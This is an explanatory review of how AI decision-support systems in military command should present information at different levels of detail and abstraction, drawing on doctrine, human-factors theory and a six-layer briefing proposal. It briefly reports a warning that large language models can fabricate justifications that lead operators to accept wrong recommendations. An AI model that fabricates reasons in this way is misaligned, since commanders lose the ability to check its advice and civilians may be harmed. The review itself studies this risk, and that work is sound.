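# How much detail to show the operators of AI-assisted military command systems

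## Who the operators are and what reaches them

Armed forces use software with artificial intelligence (AI) to filter, summarise and rank the information that reaches their staffs and commanders. Whoever designs or sets up such software has to choose how detailed and how abstract the information shown to each person should be. A crew member at a radar console, an officer planning tomorrow's flights and a general may all depend on the same sensor reading, but one description of it will not suit all three. The choice is partly a matter of human factors, the study of how people work with machines. It is also a matter of the theory of military orders, because what people in a chain of command need to know depends on what they have authority to decide. The two most important questions are when a summary misleads the person who acts on it, and whether layered presentation, which puts a short summary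 above detail that the reader can open, improves understanding from one level of command to the next.

### Command, control and the software

The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), a doctrine manual, defines command and control (C2) as a commander's exercise of authority and direction over assigned forces to accomplish a mission. NATO's definition, which some scholars find thin, is nearly the same. *AI in Military C2-Systems*, a survey by van Rijn, Saylam and colleagues for NATO's C2 centre, cites an alternative from the researchers McCann and Pigeau, who define C2 as the "establishment of common intent to achieve coordinated action". Their definition is more useful for display designers because it makes the success of C2 depend on whether people understand one another. Under either definition, software is a small part of C2. The Army lists people, processes, networks and command posts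 as the components of a C2 system.

An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to sort, summarise, predict or recommend, and leaves the decision to a person. Decision-support software dates from the 1970s (Wood, Robbins et al., *Stop Saying "AI"*, 2026). Early systems used decision trees that experts built by hand, while newer ones learn patterns from data. One model may recognise tanks in drone video, another may analyse intercepted radio traffic, and a large language model (AI that produces text) may draft the morning briefing.

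*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists six functions that together define an AI-assisted military command system, of which the Maven Smart System is the best-known American example. Such a system takes in many kinds of data, generates information for individual users, lets those users build their own displays and reports, automates steps that carry out a decision, shares its store of knowledge with other authorised users, and exchanges data directly with older military systems. Two users of the same system can therefore see quite different pictures, each correct but incomplete.

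The outputs also differ in kind, and Van Rijn and colleagues sort them into descriptions, predictions and prescriptions. An operator can check a description against sensor data, but can check a prediction only when the event occurs. A prescription, or recommendation, also depends on how someone weighed casualties, time and risk. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) call for more scrutiny of predictions about human conduct than of those based on physics, such as where a ballistic missile will land. They also observe that vendors' products tend to combine awareness, planning and prediction.

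### Four kinds of operator

Anyone who acts on what the system shows is an operator, and the word covers people with very different jobs.

A console crew watches a sensor display and decides whether to identify, warn or engage an object. The time available depends on the object's speed and distance. If an aircraft appears 100 kilometres away and flies straight towards the crew at 900 kilometres an hour, they have less than seven minutes, and they must spend some of that time finding out what it is. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest that an air defender's display show the airborne objects that might pose a threat and the friendly units available to intercept them.

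An intelligence analyst decides what an image or a message means and how much to trust it. The analyst has minutes to issue a warning and perhaps days to write a considered assessment. Of the four kinds of operator, the analyst is the most likely to see any of the raw material. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), a vision paper from U.S. Army researchers, describes a fictional Staff Sergeant Hill whose first job is to compare battlefield images and audio with the machine's interpretations of them. Hill later joins an intelligence cell and questions the software about the reasons for its risk estimates.

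U.S. air planners have longer, working to a 72-hour cycle that runs from a senior commander's guidance to the start of the day's flying. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, planners spend about 24 hours proposing and ranking targets, 30 matching targets with weapons and aircraft, and six writing the order, with some overlap between stages. They routinely handle hundreds of targets in one cycle and must coordinate aircraft, weapons, crews, radio frequencies and refuelling. Much of the working material is in spreadsheets and slides, and mixing up versions can lead to an attack on civilians or friendly troops.

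The commander chooses among options, sets limits and accepts risk. A commander may have days to consider a plan but only minutes to respond once it starts to fail, and also depends on how fast the staff works. In 2003 the air planning cycle repeatedly frustrated General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion of Iraq, because targets that had suddenly become urgent had to wait three or four days. Commanders also see less raw data than other operators and depend more on other people's summaries.

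### Reports, orders and recommendations

These operators receive reports from lower levels of the chain of command and orders from higher ones. Operators at any level can also receive the software's recommendations, along with any reasons provided for them.

Reports let a commander compare the actual situation with the plan. Each headquarters condenses what it receives before passing it on. Van Rijn and colleagues write that staffs should distil data to the essentials as it moves up the chain of command, without leaving out relevant facts. This is difficult because relevance depends on the decision the reader is about to make, which the person or program writing the summary may not know.

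Orders gain detail as they pass down the chain of command, and in the U.S. Army this is deliberate. Its doctrine of mission command leaves decisions to subordinates as far as the situation allows, so mission orders emphasise the results to achieve and leave the method open. Each order includes the commander's intent, which states the purpose and desired end state so that subordinates can still act sensibly if the plan fails. Army commanders can also delegate authority, which is the power to decide specified matters on their behalf, but they keep some decisions for themselves and can never delegate responsibility.

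An order may therefore be short on purpose, because leaving out detail often gives the subordinate room to act. When a report leaves out detail, however, the reader loses it unless they have some way to retrieve it.

Rules of engagement are the standing limits on when, where and how force may be used, and they apply whatever the order leaves open. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that a Pentagon directive requires commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to follow these rules and the law of war. *AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) points out that the directive does not cover software that only advises. The directive may soon change, since a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days (CSIS, *Defining Autonomy*).

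A recommendation has a different structure from a report or an order. McDowell and colleagues imagine a Major Mahomes who comes under attack and receives three courses of action, ranked by expected rate of success. The ranking does not show how the top two differ, so the major asks the software. One is more cautious and would achieve only part of the mission. The other would achieve all of it with slightly fewer expected casualties, but it relies on coordinated movement in several directions, and jamming has probably kept a battalion far to the west from seeing it as an option.

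The story is a good argument for giving operators reasons, provided the reasons are true. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that large language models can fabricate justifications and make users more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. The operator also has to judge any stated reason, and reading it takes time.

Much of this traffic ends up on the common operational picture, which the Army defines as a display tailored to the user's requirements and based on data that more than one command shares. Because each display is tailored, two headquarters that share data may still see different things.

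### One detection on its way up

Reports lose detail, as a hypothetical example shows. At 04:10 a radar on a ridge detects movement on a road north of a river. The detection consists of a range, a bearing, a speed and a signal strength at one instant. It is already incomplete, because the radar discards any echo below a certain strength.

Software links the detection with later ones to form a track, a numbered object with a position, a course and a speed. The track doesn't show the separate detections or the gaps between them. At 04:16 a vehicle went behind a wood, and four minutes later a vehicle came out. The software put both in the same track, though they may have been different vehicles.

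By 04:30 there are nine tracks close together. A drone has filmed them, and an image classifier gives each a 0.7 probability of being an armoured vehicle. On the map, a single symbol for an enemy armoured company replaces the nine tracks. The symbol doesn't show their count, spacing or probabilities, and it would look the same if all nine were certain to be tanks. If 0.7 is right, the best estimate is that about six of the nine are armoured.

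At brigade headquarters the symbol becomes a line in the 05:00 summary, "Enemy armoured company moving south, expected at the bridge by 06:00." The line omits the exact position, the time of the last sighting and the provenance, meaning where the information came from, when someone gathered it and what has happened to it since. It also adds an intention to use the bridge, which no sensor detected. A person or program inferred it from the direction of the road.

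Finally, the commander's screen shows two options. "Destroy the bridge before 05:45" has an expected success of 78 per cent, and "Reinforce the bridge" has 61 per cent. The screen no longer shows the company, which is now only an assumption behind the two percentages, along with the wood, the 0.7 and the guess about the bridge. If the column actually consists of farmers fleeing on tractors, the commander sees nothing to object to, because the screen doesn't describe the vehicles.

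Army doctrine names most of these stages. Data are unprocessed observations, such as the detection. Information is data that someone has organised and put in context, such as the track and the symbol. Knowledge is information analysed for its operational implications, such as the line in the summary. Understanding comes last and, by the manual's definition, requires judgment. The ranked option is hard to classify because it looks like the product of judgment, but nobody on the staff may have exercised any.

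Staffs that worked with pencils and paper maps lost many of the same details. But a commander who doubted a pencilled symbol could ask the officer who drew it, while one who doubts a symbol produced by software can trace it only if the designers kept a link from each processing step to the one before.

### Detail, abstraction and aggregation

It is tempting to describe all of these losses as "less detail". That runs together three changes that a designer can make separately.

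Detail is the number of facts shown about a thing. A track might show only its position, or also speed, heading, sensor and time of last sighting. Level of abstraction is the kind of description. "Nine vehicles on the north road" and "a threat to the division's only crossing" can describe the same column, the first in physical terms and the second in terms of what the division is trying to do. Engineers call their formal scheme for this the abstraction hierarchy. Aggregation replaces many items with one, as the company symbol replaced nine tracks.

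Information can be both abstract and detailed, like a full page on why the crossing matters, or concrete with almost no detail, like a single dot on a map. The company symbol is heavily aggregated but not very abstract, since it still stands for a physical thing in a place. If a display lacks detail, the designer can add fields. If it aggregates too much, the operator needs a way to open the symbol and see the nine tracks. If the problem is abstraction, the operator needs the connection between the vehicles and the purpose, and more facts about the vehicles will not help much. An experiment that compares "more" with "less" information may have varied detail, aggregation or abstraction.

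### Too much and too little

On the standard account, an operator needs situation awareness. Endsley's *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995) models it with attention and working memory as the critical limits on what people can take in. *Situational Awareness*, by the engineers' association IEEE, summarises the model's three levels. Perception is noticing what is there, as when a pilot reads altitude and heading. Comprehension is combining such readings to understand the situation. Projection is predicting what will happen next if nobody acts. Each level depends on those below it.

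The 05:00 summary gave the reader comprehension (an armoured company) and projection (at the bridge by 06:00) but left out perception. This helps a busy reader, but it also means that their understanding rests on perceptions they never had and cannot inspect.

Operators are usually busy. Their workload, meaning the demand that a job makes on attention and memory, tends to peak when decisions matter most. Too much detail at such a moment hides what is important and takes up time. Van Rijn and colleagues describe a kind of paralysis in commanders who have more data than they can process, and the Army manual tells commanders not to ask for excessive information because it makes the staff less likely to find what is important.

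The harm from too little detail is harder to see. It hides errors, such as the doubtful join behind the wood, and leaves the operator unable to object. It may also encourage automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without the usual checks. CSET lists this among the biases that matter especially in stressful scenarios. The operator with the least time therefore needs a summary most, but is also the least likely to notice when it is wrong.

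The Army handles the dilemma with a short list of critical information requirements, which the commander draws up around the decisions likely to arise. A shorter list is easier for the staff to remember and act on. But the manual acknowledges that no commander can foresee every need, so it includes a category of "exceptional information", which would have been on the list if anyone had thought of it, and advises subordinates to report when in doubt. That advice relies on a person who understands the commander's intent and notices when something is odd. Software that filters strictly by the list would drop exceptional information.

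Layered presentation can save time by showing a summary first and keeping the detail within reach, but someone has to know when to open the next layer. In the invented case, a hurried commander could not tell from "78 per cent" that the column was made up of tractors, or that this number needed checking more than the twenty others on the screen.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether operators open the layers and whether doing so helps them. Theories and design proposals describe what a good display should contain, but a proposal proves little until it has been tried on operators. Studies of orders can measure how closely a subordinate's understanding of the intent matches the commander's. Controlled experiments, which give some participants more explanation or more layers than others, are the best way to show that a display feature changed performance. Their tasks are simpler than war,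 though, and the participants are often not soldiers. Accident investigations examine real decisions closely but reveal little about how often the same display worked well. Accounts of systems in use show what forces actually have, but they are incomplete. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who have studied Maven closely, acknowledge that secrecy limited their analysis of current systems.

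## Theories of detail and abstraction in displays

Endsley's three levels of situation awareness describe what an operator should be aware of, but not what a screen should show to support that awareness. Several theories try to address this question. Construal level theory, from psychology, concerns how abstractly people think about distant things. The transparency model of Jessie Chen and colleagues concerns what an AI adviser should reveal about its reasoning. An older theory, from power station control rooms, starts from what the operator is trying to control.

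Its main author was Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. Rasmussen and Lind (1981), in *Coping with complexity*, described plant operators who faced thousands of instruments and, when something went wrong, hundreds of alarms. Each sensor had its own indicator, so the control room showed the plant only at the finest level of detail anyone might need. Operators coped by treating a few convenient readings as signs of the plant's condition. This worked well until a fault changed how the plant behaved, and then the same readings led them to the wrong conclusion. A radar operator might similarly suspect any aircraft outside the civil air lanes, which is reasonable on most days but fails when a storm diverts airliners.

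Rasmussen and Lind argued that complexity depends on how a system is represented, since even a simple object looks complex under a microscope. They wanted computers to describe an industrial plant at several levels, so that operators could choose the level that suited the problem.

### From purpose to physical form

The five levels of Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy apply to warships as well as power stations. For *A work domain analysis of shipboard Command and Control*, Chalmers, Burns and Bryant (2001) spent a year working out these levels for the Canadian navy's Halifax-class frigates, using manuals, interviews, training exercises and a three-day trip at sea. A later version, *Boundary, Purpose, and Values in Work-Domain Models* (Burns, Bryant and Chalmers, 2005), was the most extensive such analysis of naval work they knew of.

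| Level | What it describes | On the frigate |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Control an area of sea, reach the next location, survive |
| Abstract function | Quantities that must balance | Stocks and flows of energy, mass and other resources |
| Generalised function | Processes, whatever equipment performs them | Moving, launching weapons and decoys, generating signals, keeping water out |
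| Physical function | What the equipment can do | Capabilities of engines, rudder, weapons and decoys |
| Physical form | What the equipment is like and where it is | Location, size, condition and markings |

Abstract function is the hardest level to grasp. It accounts for resources such as fuel and missiles: the ship cannot burn fuel it does not have or turn spare missiles into fuel. Generalised function is easier. It describes processes such as moving, which is the same whether a diesel engine or a gas turbine drives the ship.

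Chalmers and colleagues trace a frigate's engine through all five levels. Its size and sound belong to its physical form. It can deliver a certain amount of power, which helps to move the ship. Moving uses fuel, and the remaining fuel determines whether the frigate can reach its next location. The engine's noise also makes it a source of signals, even if the crew don't want it to be. A single part can therefore matter to several functions, and a display that lists it under only one of them may hide the others.

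The frigate model also had to account for rules that the crew can break, such as the rules of engagement. Power-station models had treated such rules only briefly. Chalmers and colleagues call them "soft constraints" and include them in the model, along with authority and acceptable risk. The difference between these rules and physical limits matters on a screen, because a circle marking a missile's range shows which ships the crew can hit, but not which ones the rules allow them to hit.

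### Why and how, whole and part

Higher levels of the hierarchy explain why something is done, and lower levels explain how. The frigate launches a decoy to survive, using a launcher with a certain capability and location. Rasmussen and Lind thought that an operator generally needs three neighbouring levels at once: the process in question, the purpose it serves and the means that carry it out. These levels change as the operator's attention shifts.

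Zooming moves between a whole and its parts, which is different from changing the kind of description. *A Work-Centred Approach to Seeding the Development of Design Concepts* (Chalmers and Lamoureux, 2005) divides a frigate and its environment into seven part-whole levels, from geopolitics and weather down to components such as a single weapon or the rudder. An officer can zoom from a task group to one ship and then to the ship's helicopter while still looking only at where things are. Explaining why the helicopter is airborne requires another kind of description. For example, it may be searching ahead so that the group can pass safely, which an enlarged view of the helicopter would not show.

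In an interview with Chalmers and Lamoureux, one naval officer described having to decide whether to put his own frigate at undue risk to protect a more valuable ship. They placed this problem at the task-group level of the part-whole scale, because it involved both ships, and at the abstract-function level of the abstraction hierarchy, because it meant balancing risks. A map with perfect zoom would have shown him both ships but would not have helped him balance the risks.

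The two scales tend to move together, since people who look at a whole system usually also think about its purpose. Rasmussen and Lind argued, however, that each step up the hierarchy adds information about the principles and purposes that make the parts work together, rather than only removing detail. Compressing a thousand tracks will therefore never show what the force is trying to do. The software has to get that from a plan, an order or a person.

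Chalmers and colleagues found this gap on the frigate. Its sensors already supplied most of the information at the lowest levels, though rarely on one display, while nothing supplied the information at the higher levels. They derived 132 information requirements from their model. They also spent a day comparing the model with an experimental American decision-support display, which covered only a small part of it, mainly weapons, sensors and decoys. They cautioned that information missing from the display might be useful, but that only a closer study of the operators' decisions could show whether operators needed it.

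The hierarchy also helps to explain how a summary can be wrong without appearing so. The reasons for doing something are found at higher levels, while the causes of failure are found at lower ones. Rasmussen and Lind therefore recommended that operators begin at the top, see which purpose is in danger, and work down to the cause. In the river-crossing example, operators would work down from the recommendation to destroy the bridge to the doubtful join between two vehicle sightings.

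Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues (2006), in *Levels of abstraction in human supervisory control teams*, found that managers worked mostly at the two highest levels of the abstraction hierarchy and operational staff at the two lowest. This finding alone does not justify showing each group only its own levels, because it describes how people worked in existing teams, which may not be how they would work best. An operator who sees only physical form also cannot tell when a routine action has stopped serving its purpose.

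Chalmers and Lamoureux suggested that displays for people concerned with larger wholes should open with an overview and let them drill down, while displays for people concerned with parts should open with the detail and let them build an overview. On this view, the usual layered presentation, which puts the summary first, suits a commander better than a console crew.

### Several levels on one screen

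Ecological interface design is an attempt to build the hierarchy into the display. *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1990) introduced it with a thought experiment about tying a shoelace. The person cannot see or touch the shoe. They type commands to two robotic arms and read 15 meters, which show the three coordinates of each lace, each arm and the shoe. The meters provide all the measurements, but tying the knot would be very difficult, and it would be hard even to notice that a lace had broken.

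The meters leave the operator to work out everything that matters. Vicente and Rasmussen wanted displays to do this work and "make visible the invisible" by showing the result in a form the operator can perceive directly. They gave designers three principles. The abstraction hierarchy should determine what the display contains and how its parts relate. The shapes on the screen should reflect the relationships that govern the system, so that the operator can see its condition instead of calculating it. Operators should be able to act directly on what they see.

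A fuel display for the frigate, for example, might draw a ring on the chart around the area the ship can reach with its remaining fuel, and mark the next rendezvous. If the rendezvous lay outside the ring, the officer would see at once that a purpose was in danger. The display would also show the fuel level, the rate of use and the state of each engine beside the chart, so the officer could see why. One screen would therefore show physical form (the ship's position), physical function (the engines' power), abstract function (the fuel balance) and part of the ship's purpose (the rendezvous).

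An ecological display shows several levels of information in one view, whereas in layered presentation the operator has to decide to open the next level. Rasmussen and Lind's earlier proposal was closer to layering, with a few displays at the top, many at the bottom and an orderly way to move down. An ecological display reduces the risk that a hurried operator will never look at the lower levels, but it is harder to design because the designer must combine the levels without overwhelming the operator.

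*Raptor* (Hall, 2009) describes a prototype display of this type, built by Army researchers, with linked views of where units are, whether they are on schedule, what combat resources each side has and the ratio between the two forces. Like the fuel balance, the force ratio is an abstract function that software has to compute because no sensor measures it.

Vicente and Rasmussen admitted that an operator who relies on such a display has to trust the designer, because it shows only the properties the designer thought to include. If a shoelace snaps, its tension becomes important, but none of the 15 meters measures it. They argued that a display built on the hierarchy should still help in unforeseen situations, because mass and energy are conserved even when a power station has a fault.

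That reply is good for a power station but much weaker for a battle, because nothing like the conservation of energy governs what an enemy commander will do next. Vicente and Rasmussen also held that analysis alone can settle what a display should contain, leaving experiments to determine its form. In war the analysis may be wrong, and a display that turns a guess about the enemy into a clear shape could make the guess harder to doubt.

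### The case against tracks

Most naval and air displays consist of tracks, which are at the bottom of the hierarchy. In *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System*, Arciszewski, de Greef and van Delft (2009) argued that officers also work with more abstract concepts, such as formations, task groups, mission objectives and tactical patterns. Officers use these, they wrote, to go from perceiving a situation to interpreting it and predicting what comes next. A display of tracks therefore supports perception well but leaves comprehension and projection to the operator.

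Two of them, Arciszewski and de Greef, later turned the argument into a design in *A Smarter Common Operational Picture*, which adapts Rasmussen's levels to a naval force. From bottom to top, the levels are units and their positions, the units' capabilities and roles, missions and plans, the commander's intent, and the goals of the whole operation. Plans play the part that physical laws play in a power station, so the display should show when ships depart from the plan, just as a control room should show a loss of pressure.

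They illustrate the design with an imagined amphibious landing. A task group is carrying troops north-west towards a beach. Several small vessels are lying almost still to the east, within striking distance of the route, and an aircraft to the north-east is keeping its distance with its search radar on. An ordinary display shows these as a handful of tracks. In the proposed system, staff have already entered the enemy's likely courses of action, including an attack from the east by small fast boats with an aircraft scouting for them. The software matches the tracks to this pattern, and the aircraft's behaviour makes it more likely that the vessels are attack boats.

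Arciszewski and de Greef point out that the boats may instead be fishing boats, since the fishing is good in those waters. The example makes a strong case for showing patterns, because an officer watching individual tracks might not connect the aircraft with the boats until too late. But showing patterns could also mislead the officer, because the boats now look more hostile only because they fit a scenario that someone wrote beforehand, even though nothing new has been learned about them.

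The designers saw this danger and warned against "shoe-horning" observations into a few prepared cases. They feared that users would consider only the explanations the software offered or accept its choice too readily. They also expected extra work for the people who had to enter assumptions, and many competing hypotheses when the evidence was ambiguous. Some of their remedies were simple, such as a catch-all category for things that fit no pattern. They had discussed the model with naval personnel but had not yet tested its effect on performance, so their claims of faster and better decisions were still unproven.

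Rasmussen's co-author Lind became a critic of the underlying hierarchy, and Chalmers and colleagues report his complaint that there is no set process for building, revising or validating such a model. *Making Sense of the Abstraction Hierarchy in the Power Plant Domain* uses examples from power stations to argue that the hierarchy has methodological and conceptual problems. The two naval models give the critics some support. Arciszewski and de Greef mention rules of engagement at the level of overall purpose, while Chalmers and colleagues list the location of a boundary set by those rules under physical form. Both choices are defensible, but designers following different models would put the rules in different places.

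A display that shows only tracks is still inadequate, because officers need to know about formations and plans. If the screen doesn't show these, officers will work them out in their heads, with the same risk of error and no record of how they did it. The display should therefore show each pattern together with the tracks it is based on and at least one innocent explanation.

### Condensation and distillation

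In *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, an article for the U.S. Army War College, Matei and Reed (2025) argue that unequal information is a strength of mission command. They say detailed data should flow up from the field and brief guidance should flow back down. They cite research suggesting that more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse.

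The framework has two steps. Condensation turns raw reports, video and sensor data into structured records that software can search and link. Distillation selects from those records what is relevant to the commander's critical information requirements and turns it into answers, ranked options or a short narrative. In one example, a battalion commander who would otherwise have received 40 updates about bridge collapses gets a single message saying that the main supply route is compromised and that the software recommends an alternate route within four hours.

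This message is useful, and in Rasmussen's terms it does more than compress the reports. It links the bridges to the route they support and then to an action, so it supplies the "why" that 40 separate reports lack. But the commander can't trace it back to the details, such as which bridges fell, when anyone last looked at them, or whether 40 people saw the damage or one person's report was forwarded 39 times.

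Matei and Reed do want the Army to measure whether the process works, and they offer four metrics:

- data density, the number of inputs arriving each minute
- fusion latency, the time needed to turn inputs into something usable
- decision-cycle compression, the time saved between detection and action
- user trust, judged partly by how often commanders adopt the software's recommendations

In a simulation by students at the U.S. Military Academy, AI aids cut the time between detecting a target and firing on it from 11.0 minutes to 7.7.

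Three of these metrics measure volume or speed, and the fourth measures acceptance. None measures what the summary left out or whether the decision was right. If the software in the river-crossing example had discarded every hint that the armoured vehicles were tractors, the data would have been just as dense, the decision would probably have been faster, and a commander with no reason to object would have adopted the recommendation. One would expect high adoption from a trustworthy system, but also from automation bias.

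They do describe a related process in which staff review the evidence behind alerts and check their accuracy. That should catch false alerts, but it will not catch an alert that the software failed to raise, because staff would have nothing to review.

The framework also gives the full depth of information to higher headquarters and only the essentials to tactical teams. The article opens with a fictional Ukrainian intelligence officer who receives one alert about a suspected armoured column and requests a strike without looking at the underlying feeds. The strike hits a ravine, and the reader never learns what was in it.

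### When a summary is good enough

What the framework needs is a test of the summary itself. Decision theory offers a simple one. A summary is good enough for a decision if the best action given the summary is also the best action given the full data. In symbols, let *x* be the full data, *s(x)* the summary and *V(a)* the value of taking action *a*, which depends on facts that may be uncertain. The summary passes if, for every *x* that might arise,

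best *a* given *s(x)* = best *a* given *x*,

where "best" means having the highest expected value of *V(a)*. If several actions tie, it is enough that any action the summary favours is also among the best given the full data.

A summary can leave out almost all the detail and still be sufficient for a decision. A message about a blocked supply route doesn't need to specify which bridges have fallen if the alternate route is the best choice in every case, but it does if engineers could have repaired one of them in an hour. Because sufficiency depends on the decision, the same summary may be enough for a logistics officer but not for an engineer.

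This test isolates the harm a summary does by leaving out data. A staff could apply it to past cases by working out the best decision with and without the missing data. The test does not account for the reader's limits, so a tired officer with the full data may still choose worse than one with an imperfect summary, which is why people want summaries.

In an invented example, software proposes 100 targets. Eighty rest on fresh imagery, and 98 per cent of those are correct. The other 20 rest on old imagery, and only 58 per cent are correct, perhaps because vehicles have moved since. On average, 78.4 targets in the first group and 11.6 in the second are correct, which makes 90 out of 100. The software pools the two groups and shows a score of 90 per cent beside every target.

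Suppose a system gives each of 100 targets a score of 90 per cent, and the commander approves any target that scores at least 85 per cent. The commander approves all 100, and 10 of them are wrong. The score is accurate, since 90 per cent of the targets are correct, but it does not show the one difference between the targets that would have changed the decision.

If the display now shows the age of the imagery, and the staff know how unreliable old imagery is, they hold the 20 doubtful targets and approve the other 80, of which 1.6 are wrong. This prevents 8.4 wrong approvals but delays the approval of 11.6 valid targets.

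| | Pooled score only | Age of imagery shown |
|---|---|---|
| Targets approved | 100 | 80 |
| Wrong targets approved | 10 | 1.6 |
| Valid targets delayed | 0 | 11.6 |

The commander's threshold of 85 per cent makes sense only if a wrong approval does about 5.7 times as much harm as a valid one does good (85 divided by 15). If each valid approval counts as one point and each wrong one as minus 5.7, the pooled display scores about 33 points and the display with ages about 69, so the display with ages does better by the commander's own standard. This scoring gives delayed targets no value, so it probably overstates the harm of waiting.

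The same pooled score would be harmless if the threshold were 50 per cent, because the commander would approve everything with or without the ages. If the threshold were 95 per cent, the commander would make the opposite error and hold all 100 targets, including 80 that deserved approval. The pooled score gives the wrong result for at least one group at any threshold above 58 per cent and up to 98 per cent, so a designer who doesn't know the threshold can't know whether the summary is safe.

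Which details a display keeps therefore matters more than how many it keeps. A single label, "fresh" or "old", changed the decision on 20 targets. If the designer had instead added ten-digit coordinates, the vehicle type and the sensor's name to every entry, and none of these separated the reliable targets from the unreliable ones, the commander would have had far more to read and would still have approved the same 10 mistakes.

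Instead of showing the age of the imagery, the software could give each target its own score, 98 or 58 per cent, and the commander would make the same approvals. But the staff couldn't tell from a score of 58 per cent whether the cause was old imagery, cloud or camouflage, and each calls for a different response. Once they can ask for another drone flight as well as approve or hold, the age becomes useful again, because it shows that a new picture might settle the matter.

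## A proposal for six layers of mission information

A designer can keep every detail and let readers choose how much to read. Tom McDermott and Dennis Folds, of Stephenson Technologies Corporation in Louisiana, produced the most explicit military design of this kind, with partial funding from the U.S. Office of Naval Research. In *Construal level theory in the design of informational systems* (2022), they propose telling the story of a mission at six lengths, starting with a ten-second version.

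The paper describes its work as "highly conceptual" and reports no trial with users. Nobody seems to have published a test of the proposal since. But it includes time limits, templates and a worked example, so a reader can check whether someone who stops at a given layer would know enough.

### Joining rules, intent and authority

An operator usually receives the commander's intent in an order. The rules of engagement are in a different document, and a transfer of authority may arrive separately from both. McDermott and Folds consider this separation a common cause of failure because the operator has to put the three together. They call their remedy RECITAL, short for "Rules of Engagement, Commander's Intent, and Transfer of Authority Language".

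RECITAL is closer to a list of what a system should hold in one place than to a finished language. Several of its categories, including an order's purpose, key actions and desired end state, come from earlier work on making intent machine-readable.

A civilian example shows the problem. A chief executive tells the head of human resources to hire someone within two months to run the company's data work, and to present three candidates within 30 days. The intent and authority are clear. The instruction doesn't mention the company's hiring rules, because the human resources department keeps those. Its head knows where to find them, but an outsider or a computer program might not know they exist.

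McDermott and Folds place these three kinds of information on a model from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed for finding hazards. STPA treats an organisation as a stack of control loops. In each loop, a human or machine controller commands a process, receives information about it and has a model of it, meaning beliefs about its current state. For example, a drone operator steers the drone, watches its sensor feed and believes that it is over open water. The ship's captain controls the operator in the loop above. An accident can happen even when every component works properly, because a controller can act on a false belief.

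In RECITAL, orders, purposes and rules enter each loop from above. Authority determines which actions the controller may take, and the controller's interpretation of all of these becomes part of the model. Analysts normally use STPA to look for accidents, but McDermott and Folds apply it to any disruptive change. In one of their examples, a political shift requires a ship to abandon its mission, but the crew fail to do so.

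The model helps explain their central claim that operators in a hierarchy risk "misperceiving and incorrectly abstracting" what they receive. New information typically enters at the top, they argue, and some of it is lost or ends up at the wrong level of abstraction on the way down. Operators who lack a detail must ask for it or guess. A guess then joins the operator's other beliefs about the process, with nothing to mark it as a guess.

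This is plausible, but the paper gives no figures on how often it happens. It also treats all missing detail as a fault, although a commander who follows mission command leaves out the method on purpose. The paper proposes making every level of detail available at every level of command. That would help a drone operator who needs to know the purpose of a search. It would also let an admiral follow the search minute by minute, and some would find it hard not to intervene.

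### From ten seconds to an hour

McDermott and Folds compare their layers to accounts of a baseball game. Most people want the final score, some want the highlights, and a few analysts want every pitch. Similarly, a commander whose mission has succeeded may want only the result, while planners want the resources and the rules.

| Layer | Length | Content for a planned mission |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Executive summary | Up to 10 seconds, with one picture | The main outcome, and the signs that it will achieve the intent |
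| 2. Mission overview | Up to 30 seconds, with two or three pictures | The main reasons to expect success, and more about intent and rules |
| 3. Mission summary | Usually under 5 minutes | The sequence of actions, who performs them and when |
| 4. Mission brief | Usually under 30 minutes | Background, major contingencies and fuller rules of engagement |
| 5. Mission plan | Usually under 60 minutes | Every element of the plan, all reasonable contingencies and key technical details |
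| 6. Details and logs | No limit, on demand | Technical principles, maintenance history and full environmental data |

The same layers can describe a past mission, in which case layer 4 becomes an after-action report and layer 5 a full mission report.

Playing the first five layers in order would take up to 95 minutes and 40 seconds. That is reasonable the day before a mission but too long for an operator whose drone has just found something. McDermott and Folds do allow shortcuts, such as icons in a higher layer that open the details of one ship or sensor.

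Layer 4 resembles a briefing for the next higher authority, and layer 5 resembles a review with the crew who will carry out the plan. The person who approves a mission would therefore normally know less about it than the people who fly it. Most organisations work this way, and it does no harm as long as nothing in layer 5 would have changed the approval.

The templates for the top layers make it harder to notice how a plan could fail. Layer 1 states that a key outcome will achieve the intent and gives the indicators that support this. Layer 2 adds the causes. Layer 3 describes the steps and gives the planners' reasons for predicting success. Contingencies, meaning ways events might depart from the plan, don't appear until layer 4, so a reader who stops at layer 3 sees only reasons to go ahead.

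### Clearing mines in the Strait of Hormuz

In the fictional worked example, the USS Coronado has orders to clear a suspected minefield in the Strait of Hormuz, but maintenance problems with its own drones threaten the mission. It borrows the RQ-X, an experimental flying drone controlled by the USS San Diego. The Coronado's operators don't know the RQ-X well, so they prepare by watching animated maps with spoken narration, at whichever layer they need.

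**Layer 1** has two sentences: the RQ-X will find and destroy shallow mines in the strait on 15 August 2020, and it will not enter the Iranian no-fly zone.

**Layer 2** adds the mission's purpose and timetable. The purpose is to reduce the threat from mines and keep the sea lanes open. The Coronado takes control at midnight, Greenwich time, and the drone reaches the area an hour later. It can stay for two hours, finding mines down to 25 metres and destroying those no deeper than 10. The San Diego takes back control by 03:40 and must recover the drone by 04:15, when it reaches the limit of its endurance. If the return flight also takes an hour, a drone that stays the full two hours has 15 minutes to spare.

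**Layer 3** begins with the background. Images suggest that there are mines at several depths, and the Coronado has 24 hours to clear them. A careful listener can now work out that the RQ-X won't clear all the mines, because it can destroy only those in the top 10 metres.

**Layer 4** gives the reason the U.S. Navy suspects a minefield. On 13 August an Iranian-flagged research vessel moved in a pattern consistent with laying mines, while Iran asserted its right to control traffic through the strait. This layer also contains a rule of engagement that prohibits drone reconnaissance below 10,000 feet within 10 nautical miles of the Iranian coastline.

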